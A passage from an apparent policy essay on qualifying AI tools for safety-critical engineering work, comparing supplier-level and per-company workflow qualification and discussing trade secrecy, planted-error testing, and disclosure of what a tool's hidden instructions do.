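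The main objection to having each company qualify its own workflow is the effort required. Suppose a supplier spends 5,000 hours preparing the evidence for a tool and sells it to 100 companies, which works out to 50 hours per company. If each company instead spent 400 hours qualifying its own workflow, the total would be 40,000 hours, eight times as much. A workflow also changes whenever a team loses an experienced reviewer or a manager shortens the schedule, which adds to the problem. Companies could reduce the effort by reserving it for work where errors are hardest to see, such as deciding which hazards to analyze, and relying on ordinary checks for part dimensions.

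Trade secrecy affects both approaches. A supplier may refuse to reveal training data, weights or hidden instructions, which makes the tool hard to qualify by examining how it was built. Testing the workflow avoids part of this problem, since an assessor can count how many planted errors a team catches without inspecting the model. But the assessor then needs records of the team's failures, and a company may worry that a lawyer will read them later. Siddique notes that incident databases are already mostly closed to outsiders because of liability and intellectual property. EASA leaves each authority to decide what it can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

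A supplier can identify the model's version and announce changes without revealing how the model works, and it can disclose what a hidden instruction does without publishing the wording. Withholding this information is therefore harder to justify than withholding the wording or the model's workings. Disclosing what a hidden instruction does matters most when the instruction limits the search for hazards.
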